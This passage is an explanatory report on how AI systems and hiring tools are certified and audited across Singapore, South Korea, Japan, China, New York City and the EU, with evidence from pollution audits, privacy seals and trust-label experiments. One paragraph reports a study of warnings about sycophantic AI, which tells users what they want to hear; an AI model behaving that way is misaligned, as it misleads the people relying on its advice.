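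A pass is weak evidence about any single type. The bank needs at least 50 questions on discrimination by gender. If it has exactly 50 out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A model could give a sexist answer to all 25 and still score 97.5%, well above the 90% it needs. A model that should fail overall can also pass by chance. If it gives unacceptable answers to 11% of questions like those in the bank, it would pass on a sample of 1,000 about one time in six. The provider also writes the questions, so it can adjust the model to do well on them.

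Filing works as a licence to operate, because a company can't lawfully open a covered service until the authorities have accepted the file and issued a number. Officials decide whether the service is acceptable for the public to use, mainly in view of what it might say, but they don't certify how well it does its job. A careers chatbot could avoid every forbidden subject and still give useless advice, while an excellent model may have no filing because a company uses it only internally. The CAC's public lists give the service's name, its provider, the province and the date, but no test scores, so a customer can't tell whether a service passed easily or barely.

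The CAC had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The lists of filings are useful for checking that a service is legal. Providers must display their filing details to users, and some companies advertise a filing as though it were an award.

China also has voluntary certification. Certifiers need approval from the state's certification regulator, CNCA, and can certify a company's management of AI against GB/T 45081-2024, the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers can look up certificates in CNCA's public database. Certification and filing can't substitute for each other.

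### What a certificate is worth abroad

None of these countries appears to have agreed to accept another's certificate for an AI product. Singapore and South Korea do have such an agreement for simpler technology. Each recognises the other's security labels for smart devices such as home cameras, so a manufacturer can avoid repeating much of the assessment. This works because both countries check similar things, such as whether a camera has a widely known default password. AI schemes don't yet have that much in common, since South Korea's TTA certifies a model, Singapore accredits a tester and China licenses a service.

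Governments have instead produced "crosswalks", tables showing which parts of one framework correspond to parts of another. Singapore has mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 and to NIST's AI risk framework, and in May 2025 it added a mapping to NIST's guidance on generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation says this will make it easier for businesses to meet their obligations in both countries. A crosswalk can save a vendor from writing the same policy twice. But because NIST's framework is voluntary, the mapping gives a Singapore report no legal effect in the United States.

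An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the easiest kind to use in another country. The main accreditation bodies of all four countries belong to an international arrangement in which members treat each other's accreditation as equivalent to their own. An employer in Osaka can therefore give a certificate from an accredited certifier in Singapore about as much weight as a Japanese one. The arrangement covers each body only for particular standards, so a careful buyer would check that the certifier's accreditation body is covered for ISO/IEC 42001.

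In the EU, none of these documents gives the CV vendor a presumption of conformity or replaces its own assessment. The vendor could put a report from an accredited Singapore tester in its technical file, where it might be good evidence if the test CVs resembled those of European applicants. The AI Act lets the EU accept assessors based in a country with which it has a mutual recognition agreement, but no such agreement seems to cover AI. In China, a foreign certificate can't replace a filing.

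Shared test methods would make recognition easier. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. If testers in Seoul and Singapore used the same method on the same version of a tool, a buyer in either city could use both reports. The two governments might still disagree about what score is good enough, particularly on topics like political speech.

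### The four countries compared

| | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets certified or approved | Testing firms; the sandbox and AI Verify produce reports | Models, products and organisations | Nothing under the institute's guides | Generative AI services open to the public |
| By whom | AI Verify Foundation | TTA and other private bodies | Nobody; companies evaluate themselves | Provincial regulators and the CAC |
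| On what evidence | Checks of the firm's testing skills, finances and operations | Reviews against each scheme's own criteria | The company's own tests | Self-assessment, documents and fixed question banks, with official review |
| Voluntary? | Yes | Yes, with priority in government purchasing | Yes | No |
| Number | 5 firms (October 2026); 30 applications tested (May 2026) | At least 3 CAT certificates; total unclear | None | More than 600 filings (November 2025) |

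All four also have voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which the table leaves out.

Dubai's government also issues a mark, the Dubai AI Seal, which it launched in early 2025 for AI companies licensed in the emirate. It said public bodies there would give AI contracts only to companies with the seal. The seal has six grades, based on factors such as a company's activities, its number of AI staff and the value of its projects. A high grade is therefore mostly evidence of a company's size and contribution to the local economy. A small firm with a carefully tested CV tool could rank below a large one that had never tested its own.

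## Experiments, market studies and case reports on whether certification works

A seal like Dubai's or a certificate like ISO/IEC 42001 helps an employer choose a vendor only if unsound vendors have more trouble getting it than sound ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 vendors of CV tools are sound, and an audit passes 95% of them. If the audit also passes 40% of the 200 unsound vendors, 840 vendors get a certificate and 760 of those, or about 90%, are sound. Choosing at random would give an employer an 80% chance of a sound vendor, so the certificate roughly halves the risk of a bad choice. If the audit passes 90% of unsound vendors, about 81% of certified vendors are sound, which is barely better than choosing at random.

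| Of 1,000 vendors | Audit passes 40% of unsound vendors | Audit passes 90% of unsound vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound vendors with a certificate | 760 | 760 |
| Unsound vendors with a certificate | 80 | 180 |
| Chance that a certified vendor is sound | 90% | 81% |
| Chance that a vendor that failed is sound | 25% | 67% |

Bayes' rule gives (0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) for the first case. The two audits are equally good at recognising sound vendors, so the difference comes entirely from how often they pass unsound ones. No AI certifier appears to publish that rate, and it would be hard to work out, because the certifier would need to know which of its clients were unsound. The best evidence comes from other industries, where researchers could check auditors' work independently.

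### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Since 1996, many of the dirtier factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors must requalify every two years, can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

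Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, couldn't pick their auditor. Instead, the researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

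The colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new scheme reduced that share by about 80%, to around 5%.

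Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement. A public register of qualified auditors, like the one California is planning, wouldn't have helped anyone tell the honest reports from the false ones, because the same firms wrote both.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the paper found a clear fall only in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

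The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

Because Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, they can be confident that the scheme caused these changes. They can't say how much each part contributed, since every plant in the scheme got every part. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody rechecked the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, but all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at once, so this is weaker evidence of the bonus's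 effect.

Gujarat adopted only part of what the researchers had tested. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, after a three-year wait for court approval. Four years later, officials were checking the paperwork themselves but still not repeating readings on site, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which funded the evaluation. The experiment hadn't tested this version of the scheme, which lacked the check most likely to catch a false reading. Two other Indian states considered similar reforms and decided against them.

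The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, where developers and vendors usually choose and pay their own auditors. Rechecking auditors' work would be harder to adopt for AI. Pollution has legal limits and a standard measurement method, so a second team can repeat an auditor's work and get a comparable answer. A second auditor of the CV tool could do that only if the first report specified the test CVs, the settings and the required ratio, and if the vendor had kept the version the first auditor tested. A recheck might then cost much less than a factory visit.

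The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had ordered the water or electricity cut off at least once at about a tenth of them. A more accurate audit of a CV tool might change nothing if no employer or regulator acted on it.

### Who applies for a certificate

The Gujarat factories had to be audited, but when certification is voluntary, the value of a certificate also depends on who seeks one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the privacy seals that the company TRUSTe sold to websites. He compared TRUSTe's member list with the results of automated safety tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to it. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned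 for spyware.

Of 924 popular websites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of more than half a million without it. The gap remained when Edelman took account of how popular the sites were and whether they were commercial, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

His explanation is adverse selection, meaning that certification attracts the wrong customers. A dubious site has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Britain's voluntary market is based on the opposite theory, that the best vendors will be the first to pay for an audit. That theory depends on the audit being honest and hard to pass.

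In the example of the 1,000 vendors of CV tools, a certificate can become a bad sign if unsound vendors are more likely to apply. Suppose all 200 unsound vendors apply but only half of the sound ones do, because the others already have a good reputation. If the audit passes 90% of unsound vendors, it certifies 380 sound vendors and 180 unsound ones. Only 68% of certified vendors are then sound, compared with 95% of those without a certificate. With the stricter audit, certified vendors are still slightly more likely to be sound than uncertified ones, at 83% compared with 78%.

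Edelman suggests that many buyers are slow to learn to ignore a seal like this, so later members benefit from the reputation of the first ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He judged all the members by their behaviour at the end of the period, so a site that had got worse would count as untrustworthy from the start. AI certificates could follow the same path. Some early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are among the best-known companies in the world, and a small vendor can now display a certificate to the same standard.

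TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion after he circulated an early version of his paper. It said that 12% of applicants didn't get a seal and that every site that did had to change something first. Neither point refutes him. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the strict audit passes 84% and the lax one 94%, so a pass rate of 88% doesn't show which kind TRUSTe ran. The second point is stronger, because sites might have improved and still been worse than average. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, so he couldn't tell what the certified sites would have been like without certification.

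He also measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules for the seal didn't restrict, though visitors probably didn't know that. An employer who takes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of fair rankings makes a similar mistake.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. Edelman treats this as evidence that stricter checks work, but the numbers are too small to be sure. When he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, his estimate suggested the opposite, though this too could be chance. BBBOnLine's checks created a backlog, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants. TRUSTe, which had reportedly withdrawn only two seals in ten years, had several times as many members.

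### Good records and a bad product

Companies that get a management-system certificate may have differed from other companies before they applied. David Levine and Michael Toffel tried to allow for this in a 2010 study of the quality-management standard ISO 9001. They studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching certified ones with similar uncertified ones and comparing their outcomes. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and their sales and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't fall.

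Matching can account for differences that researchers can see, such as size and industry, but not for an ambitious new manager who seeks a certificate and also improves the business in other ways. Certification may therefore have helped less than these results suggest. The result on injuries is more useful for AI. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, and companies that adopted it became only a little safer, if at all. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that a vendor is well run even if its tool ranks people no more fairly than before. To test this, researchers would need certified and uncertified vendors to record harm in the same way, as companies do with injury claims.

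A company can also keep orderly records to deceive its auditor. PIP, the French company that put industrial silicone in breast implants, kept its quality-system certificate by hiding the silicone from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body it had chosen as its auditor. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone.

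German and French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a court in Frankenthal decided that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon, also in 2013, held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it.

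Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court what a notified body has to do. The judges replied in February 2017 that a notified body's role is to protect the product's end users. They found no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to do its job.

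*Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) points out that the EU court left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages directly. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had increased uncertainty, since each country applies its own liability rules. Later decisions support this concern. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

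If auditors have to investigate further only after a warning sign, they may never catch a manufacturer that is good at hiding such signs. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. A dishonest CV vendor could deceive an auditor in the same way, by showing the approval records for one model while selling another. To guard against this, the auditor could test the tool through an ordinary employer's account, without telling the vendor which one.

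The PIP case shows that a product can be dangerous for years while holding a valid certificate from a competent certifier. It can't show how often certification fails. Audits that keep dangerous products off the market rarely lead to court cases, so judging notified bodies by their scandals would underestimate how well they work.

### Whether people trust labels too much

A weak certificate does more harm if people believe it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how the public responds to AI certification labels. The researchers showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without an existing Swiss label for digital services. The systems included tools for hiring, medical diagnosis and recommending music. The label made people more willing to trust and use the AI, especially when the stakes were high.

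The researchers also interviewed 12 people. A label could relieve their worries about privacy, but it did less for their doubts about how well the AI worked, which is a real limit of many certificates. The survey participants saw only descriptions of the systems, and seeing versions with and without the label may have made the label more noticeable than it would be on a real website.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested a case close to the CV-tool example. They asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people, half saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of it. That half rated their trust in MyJob almost a point higher on a seven-point scale than the rest. In the second, with 232 people, the effect was about twice as large, and a label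 that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

MyJob, the tool in these experiments, doesn't exist, so participants never saw it assess an application. The experiments show that a label can increase trust even when people have no other evidence of a tool's quality. The longer list of principles made the label more persuasive, although it included no test results.

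The third experiment used a representative British sample of 846 people and added systems for university admissions, music and television. The label again raised trust by up to a point, but this time its effect did not clearly differ between high and low stakes. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, which could hurt a good vendor that can't afford a certificate. But the researchers told participants that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label". A real vendor would not mention the missing label, so the effect on the market may be smaller.

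Other studies have found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Of the options offered, participants most wanted AI systems to be verified, but they understood verification seals the least. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), a study of 478 people, found that calling AI in cars "trustworthy" didn't change how people judged particular situations, though it did make them see the AI as more benevolent.

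The mixed results may partly reflect who issues the label and how much researchers explain it. de Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third experiment that a panel of experts had checked the system, while a real applicant might see only a small logo. Another possible explanation, from earlier research reviewed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), is a "trust tipping point" above which a label adds nothing because the system already seems trustworthy. If that is right, labels have the most effect on trust in systems that people would otherwise doubt, sometimes with good reason.

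In *Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 experiment with 644 people, participants saw whether an AI system was certified and then used it. According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, the certificate made people more trusting and less vigilant before they used the system, but the effect faded with use. When a system proved unreliable, people felt more let down if it was certified. Job applicants can't correct a false impression through experience in this way, because they rarely find out how a CV tool ranked them or whether it was right.

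Most of these studies measure what people say, which may differ from what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings, the opposite of certificates, on 2,610 people. Some participants were warned that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective than participants who saw no warning, but its advice influenced both groups about equally. A certificate could likewise change people's questionnaire answers more than their decisions.

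The hiring experiments also don't show how certificates affect the people who buy hiring tools. Participants imagined being applicants, who usually have to accept whatever tool the employer has bought. A purchasing manager might read the certificate more carefully, or might just need one on file. Researchers could test this by giving managers several CV tools with known shortlisting ratios, putting certificates on some of the bad ones, and seeing which tools they choose.

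## What happened when audits of algorithms became compulsory

Two laws have made companies commission audits of their algorithms for long enough to leave a record, though nobody has yet run an experiment like Gujarat's on auditors of AI. New York City has enforced yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what people see. The platforms published their first two rounds of reports in late 2024 and late 2025.

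### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the CV tool shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of the city's made-up examples, a tool that scores people for "culture fit" has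 a ratio of 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women, although the lower figure comes from only 12 people.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

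The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It also leaves out validity, meaning whether the people the tool picks are better at the job. A tool that shortlisted people at random would get a ratio close to 1. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the city tells employers that the law doesn't require them to act on a bad ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Averages that hide bias

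The city lets auditors pool results from several employers, even if those employers hire for different kinds of job. A pooled figure can look perfect when every figure behind it is bad:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales jobs | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75, for women |
| Warehouse jobs | 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.75, for men |
| Both together | 700 of 2,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

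*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that averages had concealed bias in real data. The study covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics's models used the results to decide whom to recommend. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no worrying gaps at this aggregate level.

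When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to be explained by chance. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the model disadvantaged them. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana explained that earlier research had averaged across all the positions a vendor screened for. Under American employment law, positions are assessed one at a time.

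Most applicants in the data didn't state their race, and the records end before the New York law took effect, so the data don't show that any particular bias audit missed this problem. But an auditor could follow the city's rules exactly and still miss it. Requiring a separate ratio for each kind of job would help, although some kinds would have too few applicants for a reliable ratio.

### Why nobody can count the missing audits

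For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

The evidence doesn't show that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same CV tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it reached that decision.

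An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been good, or employers with bad results may not have published them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 might reasonably fear that publishing it would help rejected applicants sue.

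Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because no law makes employers publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

### A check on the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

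In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

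The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies published the results. Repeat readings exposed false reports in Gujarat in much the same way. Researchers had identified the 32 companies from audits the companies had posted, so neither review covered companies that had posted nothing.

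The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, get help from the city's technology office and check that employers renew their audits. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violators nobody has complained about.

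Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department soon afterwards. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech reported by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws. His department has also been working on pricing and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the new money will go towards checking bias audits.

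The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A city council bill introduced in May would create an office in the department to handle complaints about AI, but neither the law nor the bill changes what a bias audit has to measure.

### The EU's platform audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks each company's compliance with the act, including how it handles reports of illegal content and how it assesses the risks its service poses to society. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels accountants use.

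The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty. According to the European Commission's audit rules, reproduced by Eurlexa, "positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks the platform supplied, or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion. Otherwise the conclusion is "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), written before the first reports appeared, quotes the article's requirement that an auditor who doesn't give a positive opinion recommend specific fixes and a timetable. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion can issue a disclaimer of opinion.

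The auditors have mostly been large accounting and consulting firms. In the first round, EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

Nearly all the overall audit opinions were negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of 19 services received a negative opinion in the first round, with Wikipedia the exception. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports 19 negative opinions in the second round, one positive with comments for Snapchat, and one fully positive for the adult site Stripchat.

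Failing a single duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, so these results don't show how serious a platform's failures are. A platform that sends users some notices late gets the same overall opinion as one that neglects the safety of children.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG found that the most common failure in the second round was not telling people promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to challenge those decisions, with 43% of the reports negative on this duty. An auditor can check compliance with it by sampling records and comparing dates. Judging how an algorithm affects its users takes different methods, and the auditors did this less well.

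### How auditors tested the algorithms

Auditors worked under ISAE 3000, the international version of the British standard for assurance work. They inspected documents and settings, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers and repeated some checks themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), by Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, examines how auditors applied these methods in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

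One duty is to let users change how a recommender system chooses content for them. YouTube's auditors compared its recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them, but didn't report by how much. Facebook and Instagram's auditors confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender during the year, and reached a negative conclusion.

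Platforms also may not show advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be children. YouTube's auditors said they had validated its method of telling children from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, "reasonable certainty" meant the age the user had entered. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 21 would therefore count as an adult, and the auditor would have no reason to object. TikTok's auditors gave no opinion on whether it met its wider duty to protect children, because the Commission was already investigating it.

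Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while auditors passed other platforms on claims with little published support. If platforms learn from this, they will prefer auditors who admit fewer limits in their evidence.

The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. They recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. To check the rule on advertising to children, for instance, an auditor could run accounts that behave like 13-year-olds and see whether the accounts' interests start to shape the adverts. This would test the outcome the law regulates, though auditors would have to repeat it often because platforms keep changing their algorithms.

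Risk assessments are even harder to audit. The platform has to identify how its service might contribute to harms such as damage to elections or to children's health, and the auditor has to judge whether it did this properly and took suitable precautions. The Commission's rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but don't specify how much is enough. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* nevertheless found the audits more useful on average than the platforms' own risk assessments, because the audits go through the law article by article.

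### Benchmarks written by the platforms

Much of the DSA is vague, so auditors can't check whether a platform uses "plain and intelligible language" until someone decides what that phrase means. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms supply these benchmarks themselves. The results can be hard to compare. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers declare paid content. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, yet all eight platforms passed.

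*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. These problems matter because researchers and regulators rely on what platforms publish about their own content moderation.

In the auditors' defence, they can't apply criteria that nobody has written. The rules let them criticise a platform's benchmark in their comments, but the platform still passes. KPMG refused to give an opinion on TikTok's protection of children, but it was at least open about the omission. Solarova and colleagues also accept that very rigid tests could suit some platforms badly and soon go out of date.

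The European Commission treats the audits as one source of evidence among several. By the time KPMG reviewed the second round of audits, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had finished, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. Platforms must respond to their auditor's recommendations in a separate report, and the Commission requires them to publish the audit within three months of receiving it.

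The case of X suggests that this may not be enough. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than the others and faulted X on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO. A company may have good reasons to change auditors, but other auditors will have noticed that the most critical one was replaced. Albert also questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits.

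### Designing the next audit laws

The two laws have nearly opposite weaknesses.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | The DSA's Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers whose tools meet the definition, in their own judgement | Services that the Commission has designated |
| Criteria | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | All the duties that apply, often with the platform's own benchmarks |
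| Auditor's access | Records of past results, or test data; no right to inspect the model | All relevant data and premises |
| Publication | A summary on each employer's website, with no central collection | A public version of the report; regulators also receive the audit |
| Enforcement | Up to $1,500 per violation per day, mostly after complaints | Commission investigations and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

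New York's fixed formula is narrow, but anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. A reader of a DSA report often can't tell what the auditor did, let alone repeat it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit law could combine a few compulsory measurements like New York's with the DSA's right of access, so that auditors could also look for problems those measurements miss.

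The DSA avoids null compliance because the Commission publishes a list of the services it covers, so anyone can see which ones haven't produced a report. Two services, Temu and XNXX, were missing from the second round. New York could get some of the same benefit by making employers register every automated hiring tool they use and give a reason for any they consider exempt. Enforcement staff could then check a random sample of exemptions without waiting for complaints from applicants, who probably never knew about the tool.

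Illinois has solved part of this problem with its size thresholds for AI developers. But its auditors will check whether developers comply with their own frameworks, which risks the same trouble as the DSA's benchmarks. Illinois could also learn from X's change of auditor by requiring AI developers to announce when they replace an auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one, as companies listed on American stock exchanges must already do for their financial auditors. Such a rule would be a small burden, and would at least make it embarrassing for a developer to drop an auditor over a correct finding.
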